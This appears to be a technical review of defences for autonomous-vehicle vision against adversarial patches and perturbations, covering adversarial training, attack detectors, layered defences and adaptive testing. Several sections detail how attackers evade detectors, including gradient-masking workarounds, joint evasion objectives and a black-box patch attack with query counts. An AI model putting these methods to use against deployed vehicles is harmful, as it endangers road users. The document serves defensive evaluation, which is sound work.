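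| Latency | None. | 0.16 ms for *AD²*, about 20 ms for simple filters, 44 ms to 30 s for patch removers. In *AdROD*, rival run-time defences took 1.1 to 96.6 times as long per image as the undefended detector. |
| Training effort | With K attack steps, K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, or less with shortcuts. Patches made in advance take 4.5 to 49.4 hours each in the tests by Lee and colleagues. | None for simple filters. Trained patch finders need a large and varied set of attacked images. **Weak evidence** on the hours required. |
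| Coverage | Best against attacks similar to those in training. In *AdROD*, a detector trained on stop-sign patches still failed on more than half of the attacked images of cars. | Limited to attacks with the property that the defence looks for or destroys. **Weak evidence**, because many tests used attackers who did not know about the defence. |
| Upkeep | Retraining and rechecking the whole driving model for new attacks and new model versions. **Weak evidence**: neither comparison followed a defence over time. | Updating the detector separately, and resetting thresholds when the model or camera changes. **Weak evidence**, for the same reason. |

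## Ways to combine training and detection, and how the layers interact

Deng and colleagues recommended combining several defences. A car could run both a hardened model and an attack detector, so an attack would have to get past both. How much this helps depends on whether the two layers fail on the same attacks, which cannot be determined by testing each layer separately.

### The arithmetic of two layers

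Suppose an attacker makes 100 patches, of which 20 fool the hardened model and 20 escape the detector. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the detector misses 20% of the 20 successful patches, so four of the 100 succeed unnoticed.

If the detector misses exactly the 20 patches that beat the model, all 20 succeed unnoticed. If it misses only patches that the model withstands anyway, none do. The same two test results are therefore consistent with any figure from 0 to 20%. In general:

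share of attacks that succeed unnoticed = share that beat the hardened model × share of those that the detector misses

A developer has to measure the last term, the miss rate on attacks that already beat the hardened model. This means generating attacks against that model, keeping the successful ones and running the detector on those alone. Better hardening means more attacks are needed, because fewer succeed. If 1,000 attacks leave 200 successes and the detector misses 40 of them, the true miss rate is probably between 15% and 26%. If 100 attacks leave 20 successes and the detector misses four, it could be from about 6% to 44%.

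The true figure may be better or worse than an estimate that assumes independence. The natural-looking patches in APDE got past most defences but did less harm to the object detector, which is the favourable case. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for patches that get past both, and attackers have already used a single attack to defeat several weak defences combined.

Two detectors can also run on the same frames. The table is based on the assumptions that each detector has a false positive rate of 5% and catches 80% of attacks, that their errors are independent, and that the camera takes 20 frames a second.

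| Rule for raising the alarm | False positive rate | Flagged clean frames per hour | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 3,600 | 80% |
| Either of two detectors | 9.75% | 7,020 | 96% |
| Both detectors | 0.25% | 180 | 64% |

The 9.75% is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, which assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. They are not independent if a mural sets off both detectors. The false-alarm rate can then be as low as 5% if either detector can raise the alarm, and as high as 5% if both must agree.

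### A detector in front of a hardened model

The simplest arrangement runs the attack detector and the hardened model on every frame, with neither modified. If the detector raises no alarm, the planner uses the model's output. If it raises one, the car checks another sensor or slows down, and can still use the output of a model that resists some attacks.

If the model takes 30 milliseconds and the detector takes 20, running them in parallel adds no delay, provided the processor has enough capacity for both. The alarm still arrives before the model's output.

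Hardening makes a model less accurate on clean images, and the detector's false alarms add to that loss. Suppose an ordinary model reads 99% of clean signs correctly and the hardened one reads 97%. If the car also discards the 5% of clean frames that the detector flags, it has a correct reading in about 92% of clean frames.

A layer that removes suspicious regions can do much more damage than this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving (2025)* tested two patch removers on traffic signs. The recognition model detected only 4% of unattacked signs with NutNet and 97% with NAPGuard, but NAPGuard also seemed to give the least protection. NutNet may have done so much worse here than on photographs of people because a road sign, much like a patch, is a compact, high-contrast graphic. Hardening the model would not help, because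 the model cannot read a sign that the remover has already painted over.

### Purification followed by a model trained on purified images

Purification changes what the model sees, so a model trained on raw camera frames may do worse on purified ones. The developer can train it on purified images instead:

1. The trainer computes an attack against the purifier and the model together.
2. The purifier processes the attacked images and some clean ones.
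3. The trainer updates the model's weights on the results.
4. In the car, every frame passes through the same purifier before it reaches the model.

Purifying every frame adds the purifier's full delay to each one, which ranged from about 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds in tests by Chen and colleagues. False alarms can't occur because there are no alarms, but any damage the purifier does affects all clean frames.

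Training also becomes slower, because every attack step has to run the purifier. At one second per image, one pass through the 118,000 photographs used for PBCAT, with seven attack steps each, would take 9.6 days on one processor. The trainer could save time by generating attacks against the model without the purifier, but the purifier might then remove most of those attacks, and the model would learn little from the rest.

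A model trained on purified images might learn to correct the purifier's errors. Chen and colleagues found that random resizing, padding or noise made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres too close, but they did not try training a model on images altered in this way.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) make a similar suggestion in *Segment and Complete*, which introduced the patch remover SAC. Because SAC paints patches black, they propose fine-tuning the object detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, but they did not test this either. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) applies adversarial training to the purification step itself.

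### A cheap monitor that switches on a costly defence

A slow defence becomes more practical if a fast monitor checks each frame and the defence processes only those the monitor flags. *AdROD*, for example, uses a monitor to decide when to switch on its defence.

The average delay per frame is c + p × C, where c is the monitor's time, p is the share of frames it flags and C is the slow defence's time. If the monitor takes 1 millisecond and flags 5% of clean frames, and NutNet takes 71 milliseconds, the average delay in ordinary traffic is 1 + 0.05 × 71 ≈ 4.6 milliseconds. Each flagged frame still takes 72 milliseconds, and the monitor may flag every frame during an attack, so the car needs enough spare time for that delay.

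False alarms do less harm here because they trigger extra processing instead of braking. In APDE, NutNet lowered AP on clean images by 3.3 points. If it ran on only 5% of clean frames, the average loss would be roughly 0.2 points, assuming those frames were typical.

A car can also run a hardened model only on flagged frames and an ordinary model on the rest, though it has to keep both in memory. Zhang and Wang's object detector scored 72.1 mAP on clean images before hardening and 48.0 after. If the attack detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames and the hardened version handled those, the combined score on clean images would be around 70.9.

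The drawback is that the slow defence receives only the attacks the monitor detects. If the monitor misses 20% of attacks and the slow defence stops 95% of those it receives, the arrangement stops 76% of all attacks, compared with 95% if the slow defence ran on every frame.

### One model that classifies and rejects

A classifier can act as its own attack detector if it refuses to answer when its confidence is low. Ordinary adversarial training is a poor basis for this, because it rewards the model for being confident on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed the training so that confidence falls as the attack grows. The method is known as CCAT. Its target for an attacked image is a mixture:

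target = λ × (100% on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (equal shares for all labels), with λ = (1 − size of change / ε)¹⁰

For example, if a model has ten classes of sign and an attack on a stop sign uses a tenth of the permitted change ε, λ is 0.35, so the target is 41% for "stop sign" and 6.5% for each of the other nine classes. If the attack uses half the permitted change, λ is 0.001 and the target is about 10% for every class. This training is meant to make the model unsure about attacks larger than any it saw in training, too.

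Half of each training batch consists of clean images, on which the model learns to be confident as usual. The attack used in training searches for the change that makes the model most confident in a wrong label, because the model will reject a wrong label if its confidence is low. After training, the developer sets the confidence threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. Checking the threshold adds only one comparison per image, but at 20 frames a second, a 1% rejection rate means about 720 rejected frames an hour.

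Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with ordinary adversarial training on half-clean batches, and let both models reject images under the same 1% rule. The table shows each model's error rate on the images it accepted. The house numbers come from street photographs (SVHN), and the small photographs come from CIFAR-10.

| Test | House numbers, ordinary hardening | House numbers, CCAT | Small photographs, ordinary hardening | Small photographs, CCAT |
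|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Attack used in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same kind of attack, twice the limit | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Ten pixels changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Three-pixel border changed freely | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT did better on clean images and on most of the unfamiliar attacks. Against the border attack, the one closest to a patch, the benefit ranged from a drop of 30 points on house numbers to 13 on photographs. On photographs, CCAT was slightly worse against the attack used in training, and about two thirds of the accepted images were still misclassified.

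CCAT is also hard to test properly because a single attack can make it look much safer than it is. On images of house numbers, the strongest single attack produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the same change raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, instead ask whether the model's answer is wrong. The best hardened models label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a detector that rejects every attacked image also discards many correct answers.

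Their method relies on the probability that the model assigns to the true label. If the model predicts "stop sign" with 70% confidence and is right, this probability is 70%. If it is wrong, the true label can have at most 30%. So whenever the model is more than 50% confident, the true label's probability is above 50% if the prediction is right and below 50% if it is wrong. The true label is not available during driving, so Pang and colleagues add a small second output that learns to estimate this probability. The two outputs share most of the network, which keeps the extra computation low.

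They prove that the separation still holds if the estimate is accurate enough and the model's confidence exceeds a slightly higher threshold. For an error setting of 0.1, the threshold is 1 / (2 − 0.1), or about 53%. But in the car, nobody can check the error on a particular image, because that also requires the true label.

The practical gain was small. A hardened model labelled 53.6% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. Rejecting low-confidence images, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly labelled clean images, raised accuracy on the rest to 57.2%. Rejecting by the actual probability of the true label would have raised it to 88.8%. In a test with a stronger attack, rejecting by the learned estimate of that probability gave 58.2% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for plain confidence.

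The ten-step results also give a rough estimate of the miss rate on attacks that beat the hardened model. The confidence threshold missed 82% of these attacks if it rejected 5% of the attacked images that the model had labelled correctly, or 69% if it rejected 20% of them. Both figures are far above the 20% miss rate in the opening calculation, but they come from faint changes to small photographs, so they may not apply to patches on road signs.

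Pang and colleagues cite an argument that rejecting attacked inputs reliably is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. They reply that their estimate is easier to learn. In their test, fooling both outputs took changes about 2.6 times as large on one measure and 3.8 times as large on another. But the test counted an attack as successful only if it scored above the median training image. A car that used the median as its threshold would reject about half of all ordinary frames. A practical threshold would be lower, so the attacker would need a smaller change.

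### Training the run-time defence on attacks

Adversarial training can also harden the detector instead of the driving model. SAC's patch finder first learns from 55,000 images with patches made in advance to fool the object detector. Liu and colleagues then train it on patches made to fool the finder itself:

minimise λ × (error on clean images) + (1 − λ) × (error on images with the patch that fools the finder most)

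λ was set to 0.3. The training does not involve the object detector, and it needs no human labels because the position of each patch is already known. One pass took eight hours on ten graphics cards. Adversarial training of the object detector itself took 32 hours per pass on the same machine and ran for ten passes.

A last step, shape completion, extends an incomplete mask. Suppose the patch is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the tolerance is 20%. SAC covers every square of that size that differs from the finder's mask in at most 2,000 pixels. If the finder misses 1,500 patch pixels and wrongly marks 300 others, the true patch differs from the mask in 1,800 pixels, so SAC covers the whole patch and may also cover some background.

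Liu and colleagues tested each step on COCO photographs with patches of this size. The attacker knew about the defence and attacked the whole system.

| Defence | mAP under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Adversarially trained object detector | 18.6 |
| Patch finder trained only on patches made in advance | 18.7 |
| Patch finder also trained on patches made to fool it | 40.5 |
| The same, with shape completion | 44.0 |

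Without adversarial training, the patch finder was almost useless against this attacker. With it, SAC kept the undefended detector's score of 49.0 on clean images, while hardening the object detector lowered that score to 40.2. This comparison probably understates the benefit of hardening, since PBCAT later protected the same type of detector much better. SAC stayed above 40 mAP against two other attack methods, but its result may not hold widely either, since Zheng and colleagues later found it easy to bypass.

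Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, train a run-time defence that moves the camera to new viewpoints and combines the views. This helps because a patch rarely works equally well from every angle. They prepare a varied set of patches in advance to avoid computing new ones throughout training, and report a 95% reduction in attack success rate across tasks that include object detection for driving. A car has to stay in its lane, so it can't choose its viewpoint freely, and each extra view adds 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second.

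### How the layers affect each other

Hardening can make attacks easier to detect. A hardened model resists faint changes, so the attacker needs a larger or stronger pattern, which is usually easier to see. SAC, by contrast, is weaker against faint patches. Its protection declined when Liu and colleagues limited how much the patch could change each pixel, because the patches became too faint to find. A hardened object detector behind SAC might resist many of those patches, so there is good reason to expect the two layers to complement each other, but Liu and colleagues did not test them together.

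Hardening can also remove the signal that a detector relies on. In the earlier feature squeezing example, the attacked stop sign scored 1.5 because coarsening the image greatly changed an ordinary model's prediction. A hardened model's predictions change more gradually. Under a successful attack, it might give "speed limit" 55% on the attacked image and 48% on the coarser copy, a score of only 0.14. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first attack and miss the second.

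Results on hardened models fit this concern. Pang and colleagues tested how well five older detection methods, which look for unusual patterns inside the network, could separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones. This differs from the usual task of telling attacked images from clean ones. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a correctly classified image gets a better score than a misclassified one, so guessing gives 0.5. The five methods scored 0.46 to 0.66, while the model's own confidence scored 0.77. Pang and colleagues had adjusted the methods' settings for hardened models but did not include an ordinary model for comparison, so the test did not measure how much hardening lowered the scores.

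Stutz and colleagues compared hardened models' confidence on clean and attacked images. After ordinary adversarial training, confidence was only slightly lower on attacked images, so a threshold caught few of them. The gap was much wider with CCAT, which trains the model to be less confident on attacked images.

If the developer retrains the driving model but keeps a detection threshold set on the old model's outputs, the number of false alarms can change sharply. If the threshold flagged 5% of clean frames before retraining and 12% after, the number of wrongly flagged frames at 20 frames a second would rise from 3,600 to 8,640 an hour. A change in the other direction would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. A patch finder that uses only pixels, such as SAC's, keeps its false positive rate when the driving model changes. The developer still has to remeasure its miss rate on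 successful attacks, because different attacks will beat the new model.

### Measured conflicts between protections

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to test whether protections interfere with each other. They measured each protection alone and then in pairs. They counted a pair as conflicting if combining the two lowered accuracy on clean or attacked images by more than 10 percentage points, or if one protection weakened the other by more than a set amount.

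Szyller and Asokan combined adversarial training with three ways for owners to prove that someone has stolen their model or data. In one, watermarking, the owner trains the model to give randomly chosen labels to 100 unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the watermark still worked with adversarial training, but adding it lowered accuracy on attacked images from 82% to 65%. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the random labels make it easier for attacks to cause a wrong answer.

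Adversarial training weakened "radioactive data", a method that makes faint changes to some training images so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. Adversarial training replaces every training image with an attacked version, and the owner's signal fell from 0.202 to 0.003, while accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 81%. A third method, which compares how a model responds to its training images and to other images, did not conflict with adversarial training.

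Training the watermark separately from the main task raised accuracy on attacked images from 65% to only 69%. *Elevating Defenses (2023)* proposes making the watermark images by adversarial training too, so they resemble the attacked images the model already learns from.

The size of the watermark effect is uncertain. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even the best hardened models had difficulty exceeding 67% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so 82% for a small network suggests that the test attack was weak. The effect still matters to a car manufacturer that wants to watermark a hardened driving model, because the watermark could remove some of the protection gained in training.

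Szyller and Asokan did not test run-time attack detectors, and their definition of conflict would have to change to cover them. They assume that adding a second protection can at best leave the first one's score unchanged. Two layers against the same attack should do better together than either alone, so evaluators would need to judge whether the improvement justifies the extra false alarms, delay and lost accuracy. The number of tests also grows quickly as defences are added. Five defences can form 26 combinations of two or more, including 10 pairs.

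### The missing driving experiment

No published driving experiment seems to test an adversarially trained model alone, an attack detector alone, and the two together on the same attacks. Chen and colleagues tested their defences one at a time, though they suggest that combining several filters or models may be necessary. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* adds each of its comparison defences separately to an ordinarily trained model and uses attacks fixed in advance. *AD²* places its detector in front of unhardened driving models.

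Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider "unified" defences, which combine several techniques, best suited to autonomous systems. Most of their examples pair detection with recovery and don't include an adversarially trained model. One example, SpecGuard, protects drones against falsified sensor data and recovers in 92% of cases, using 15% more computation. They also write that such combinations still need thorough testing across the range of conditions autonomous systems meet.

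Deng and colleagues tested adversarial training and detection separately, so their results say little about how well the two would work together. After adversarial training, the IT-FGSM attack still succeeded against the Epoch steering model 39.3% of the time, and feature squeezing missed 22% of attacks. If that miss rate applied to IT-FGSM, between 0 and 22% of attacks could succeed unnoticed, and the figure would be 8.6% if the two defenses failed independently.

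## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Many of the run-time defences described so far were tested against attacks designed only to fool the driving model. An adaptive test measures how much protection remains when the attacker knows the defence.

### Building an adaptive test

Suppose a car runs a sign classifier together with an attack detector that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold τ. The attacker's stickers have to make the classifier choose the wrong label and also keep the detector's score below τ. A tester can extend the two-part objective described earlier to include this threshold and any randomness:

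minimise over δ: average over r and t of [ J(fᵣ(t(x + δ)), y*) + μ · max(0, Dᵣ(t(x + δ)) − τ) ]

Here x is the image of the sign, δ the sticker pattern, f the classifier and y* the label the attacker wants. J is low when the classifier gives that label, and D is the attack detector's score. The average covers viewing conditions t, such as distance and light, and any random numbers r that the defence draws.

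The second term is zero whenever the score is below the threshold. With τ = 0.3, a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.2μ, while a score of 0.25 adds nothing, so the search then only has to fool the classifier. If μ is too small, the search finds stickers that fool the classifier but set off the alarm. If μ is too large, it produces stickers that don't fool the classifier. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and the tester should repeat the search with many values of μ.

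Testing a patch remover requires only the first term, because the tester can treat the remover and the classifier as one system and attack its final output. For a check that compares several frames, x must be the whole sequence.

An attack's success can depend on the exact form of its objective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked a detector that ran a network 30 times with random neurons switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. With their first combined objective, the detector still caught 60% of attacks, because the parts of the objective differed so much in scale that no single weight worked. They then searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who had tried only the first attack would have greatly overrated the detector.

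Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the developer has settled every detail of the defence. If the developer then retrains the model or changes the threshold, the test has to start again with new attacks. For example, patches made against already hardened detectors did more damage than the original patches.

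### Masked gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that spoils the gradient can pass a test even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can cause it, and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients.** A defence that reduces 256 brightness levels to 16 turns a pixel of 120 into 119. It does the same to 121, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But a change to 128 would give 136. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's output, then calculates the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged.
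- **Random gradients.** If the defence resizes each image at random, the gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A purifier may pass the image through a network many times. If each pass halves the gradient, a hundred passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The attacker can search only among images that the purifier leaves unchanged, or again treat the purifier as if it did nothing.

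Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table shows accuracy under attack for three of the seven.

| Defence | Developers' own attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of brightness, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
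| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which purifies images with an image generator | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Adversarial training with PGD was much more robust, with 47% accuracy under attack, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported.

Coarse encoding combined with adversarial training scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not work properly through the encoding. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained model. A developer who trains a model behind a purifier therefore needs a training attack that works through the purifier, or the combination may be weaker than the adversarially trained model alone.

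Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- An attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack finds nothing.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

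They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. Under a ten-step PGD attack limited to changes of 4 brightness levels, a hardened network labelled 50.9% of images correctly, and adding the noise seemed to raise this to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, slightly worse than without the noise.

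### Which defences failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six did much worse than reported even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. When the attacks also targeted the detectors, five gave no extra protection and three gave only a little.

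Some detectors relied on quirks of the test images. One looked for a statistical pattern that distinguished attacked pictures of handwritten digits from clean ones. The pattern arose because the attacks slightly changed the pictures' borders, which are almost always black. The difference disappeared on colour photographs. A detector tuned on images from one camera or one city could rely on a similar quirk.

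The detector that switches off random neurons did best. To fool it on small photographs, an attacker had to change the images about five times as much as for an undefended network, though people still couldn't see the changes.

Combining several weak detectors may not produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations. One was feature squeezing with two coarser copies of each image, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. The paper's attack succeeded on every image. For small photographs, the average score after the attack was 0.168, below the 0.225 of unaltered photographs, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

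Another combination, tested by He and colleagues, joined three unrelated detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. They measured the size of an attack by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Fooling the undefended network took a change of 0.11, and fooling the network and all three detectors took 0.18. In a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, this is an increase from about 0.5 to about 0.8 brightness levels per pixel value.

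They also checked how often an attack made for one detector fooled the others:

| Attack made to evade | Also evades detector A | Also evades detector B | Also evades detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | – | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | – | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | – |

Detector C added almost nothing to detectors A and B, since attacks that evaded either of them nearly always evaded C. A and B each stopped about half of the attacks made for the other, but most of that protection disappeared once the attacker targeted all three together. A developer measuring how often two layers miss the same attacks should therefore use attacks designed against both layers, because the overlap on older attacks can be much smaller.

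By 2020, nearly all new defence papers at the main machine learning conferences included an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and got past all of them. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the developers had tried.

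One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was a detector that adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the model's class scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce images that the model classifies with either unusually high confidence or a very narrow margin. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until the model gave it the same scores as an ordinary photograph from another class. This cut the detection rate to 17%, and it fell to zero when they also averaged over the random noise.

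Another of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly with every small change to the image. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. The new attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Several other defences also weakened adversarial training when combined with it.

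Detection may still be useful behind a hardened model, despite these failures. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a hardened model is hard to trick into giving an altered image the same scores as a photograph from another class, so their attack on the noise detector would probably fail against one. They leave open whether a better attack exists. Almost all of the broken defences also dealt with faint changes to small images, so their failure is weaker evidence about defences against patches. APDE ran adaptive attacks on nine patch defences, and some failed easily while others were barely affected.

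### A theoretical reason to doubt strong claims

Pang and colleagues had to answer Tramèr's (2021) argument that rejecting attacked images is nearly as hard as labelling them correctly. Tramèr's paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a model that can reject attacks up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks up to half that size.

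Some models can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a model is robust on an image x up to size e if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance e of x. The distance could be the largest change to any pixel.

The new classifier never rejects an image. It runs the original model on its input z and returns the label if there is one. If the model rejects z, the classifier searches all the images within e/2 of z until it finds one that the model accepts, and returns that label. Suppose that an attacker has changed x into z by at most e/2. The proof then goes like this:

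1. If the model accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within e of x.
2. If the model rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the model accepts x.
3. The search may find another image, x′, before it reaches x. Since x′ is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, x′ is at most e from x.
4. The model accepts x′ and never gives a wrong label within distance e of x, so the label of x′ is correct.

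The new classifier therefore resists attacks of size e/2 on every image where the original model resisted attacks of size e. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier, because with e/2 = 4 brightness levels and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, its search could cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. But it needs no more training data than the original model. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, it would be surprising to find a classifier that far outperformed the best known ones, even if it were extremely slow.

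This gives readers a way to check a published detector. Its results imply that

accuracy with rejection ≥ 100% − error on clean images − false positive rate − miss rate

One detector from 2021 had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%. These total 44%, which implies a classifier that is at least 56% accurate against attacks half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10% against attacks of that size. The detector's developers had used an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

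The theorem does not prove that any of these 12 results is wrong, because nobody has ruled out a more robust classifier that uses unlimited computing power. But later attacks defeated many of the detectors. Later attacks cannot overturn the results of certified defences, and those results fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison resisted changes of 4 levels on 39% of images, and a certified detector resisted changes of 8 levels on 37%.

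The proof does not carry over directly to patches, because it relies on two changes of size e/2 adding up to no more than e. Suppose one patch on the left of a sign turns x into z, and another on the right turns z into x′. Then x′ differs from x in two separate places, which no single small patch could do. A detector that handles any single patch may still fail on x′, so step 4 no longer follows.

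The theorem also gives little reason to doubt a check against a second sensor. The proof still works if x is a camera image together with a LiDAR point cloud and the attacker can alter only the image. But the resulting classifier also uses both sensors, and it could easily be more robust than any image-only classifier because the attacker has not altered the point cloud. A high detection rate would therefore not imply anything implausible. The second sensor must still provide the information needed to classify the object, and LiDAR cannot be used to read a sign. Earlier frames from the same camera help less than a second sensor, since the same stickers appear in all of them.

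### Judging a published test

A reader can use these questions to judge a test of a defence:

| Question | What a good test includes |
|---|---|
| Did the testers make new attacks against the full system? | Attacks that go through the purifier, attack detector and driving model together, made after the last change to any of them |
| Did they vary the weight between the two aims? | A range of weights, and for each one the share of attacks that fool the model without an alarm |
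| Do unlimited attacks succeed? | A success rate that rises to 100% as the permitted change grows |
| Did they try simpler attacks? | Random changes, one-step attacks and attacks borrowed from another model, all of which do worse than the main attack |
| Did the attack run long enough? | Evidence that more steps, restarts and random draws no longer help |
| How did they count successes? | An image counts as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it |
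| Did they report false alarms? | The share of attacks caught at a stated false positive rate |
| Does each layer help? | A comparison with adversarial training alone under equally strong attacks |

The question about unlimited attacks is the easiest to check. With no limit on changes, the attacker can replace a picture of a stop sign with an ordinary photograph of a speed limit sign. The model will read it as a speed limit sign, and an attack detector that looks only at the image has no basis for flagging it. If the test attack cannot find anything that works as well, its search is faulty.

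Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%, but a detector used in a car also needs to be tested at much lower false positive rates.

### When evading the detector weakens the attack

An adaptive attacker may find that the two aims conflict. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested this with SpaNN, their detector that examines clusters of strongly activated neurons at many thresholds. They trained patches that hide people from YOLOv2 with the objective

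(1 − γ) × (loss for hiding people) + γ × (SpaNN's detection score)

The test used seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95, with five patches for each. As γ increased, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches hid fewer people from YOLOv2. Once the patches began to escape detection, their success rate fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate.

This conflict makes sense because SpaNN looks for the strong activations that a patch often needs. A similar conflict arose in APDE's adaptive attacks on Z-Mask and Jedi. A detector that relies on something the attack needs should be harder to evade than one that relies on an accidental feature, such as the black borders around the handwritten digits.

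The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because counting the neurons above a threshold and grouping them into clusters can both shatter gradients. Some of the weakening could therefore come from a poor search. A gradient-free attack would help show whether it does. The evasion part of the objective clearly had some effect, because the same patches also got past several other detectors they were not designed to evade.

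The detection rate in this test also covers all patched images, including those where the patch failed to hide anyone. A defender needs to know how often a patch hid someone without raising an alarm, and the two separate curves do not show this. If a patch hides people in 40% of images and SpaNN detects 70% of all patched images, undetected successes could be anywhere from 0 to 30% of images. The test used photographs of pedestrians, so the trade-off may differ for stop signs.

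### What an attacker at the roadside can do

Most of these tests give the attacker access to the model and the detector, and unlimited attempts. Someone putting stickers on a sign has much less access and fewer attempts. They usually cannot see the car's confidence scores or whether the detector raised an alarm, and the stickers have to work from many distances and angles.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an attack can work without access to the model's internals. The attack, PatchBandit, sends images to the object detector and receives only boxes, labels and confidence scores. It chooses a promising position for the patch, tries random variations of the pattern and moves towards those that lower the detector's confidence in the main object. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

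An attack counted as successful if it cut the confidence score for the object by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower. The table gives the median patch size and number of queries.

| Object detector | Attacks that succeeded | Patch size, share of image | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

The paper's text gives a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, which does not match its table. A larger fixed patch, covering 14.8% of the image, needed 133 queries on YOLOv5 but succeeded less often, at 71.1%. An earlier attack of this kind used about 110,000 queries.

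Even 177 queries are hard to make on the road. Each query needs a different pattern, so the attacker would have to use a screen or projector, or keep replacing the stickers. If each approach took 30 seconds, 1,079 approaches would take nine hours. The attacker would also see only whether the car stopped, not its confidence scores, and attacks with so little information usually need many more queries. None of the object detectors had a defence, and an attacker facing one would have to work out how to evade that too.

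PatchBandit also makes each patch for a single image, which is easier than making one that works throughout a vehicle's approach to a junction. In a small trial by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, printed patches caused errors on other objects and from other viewpoints.

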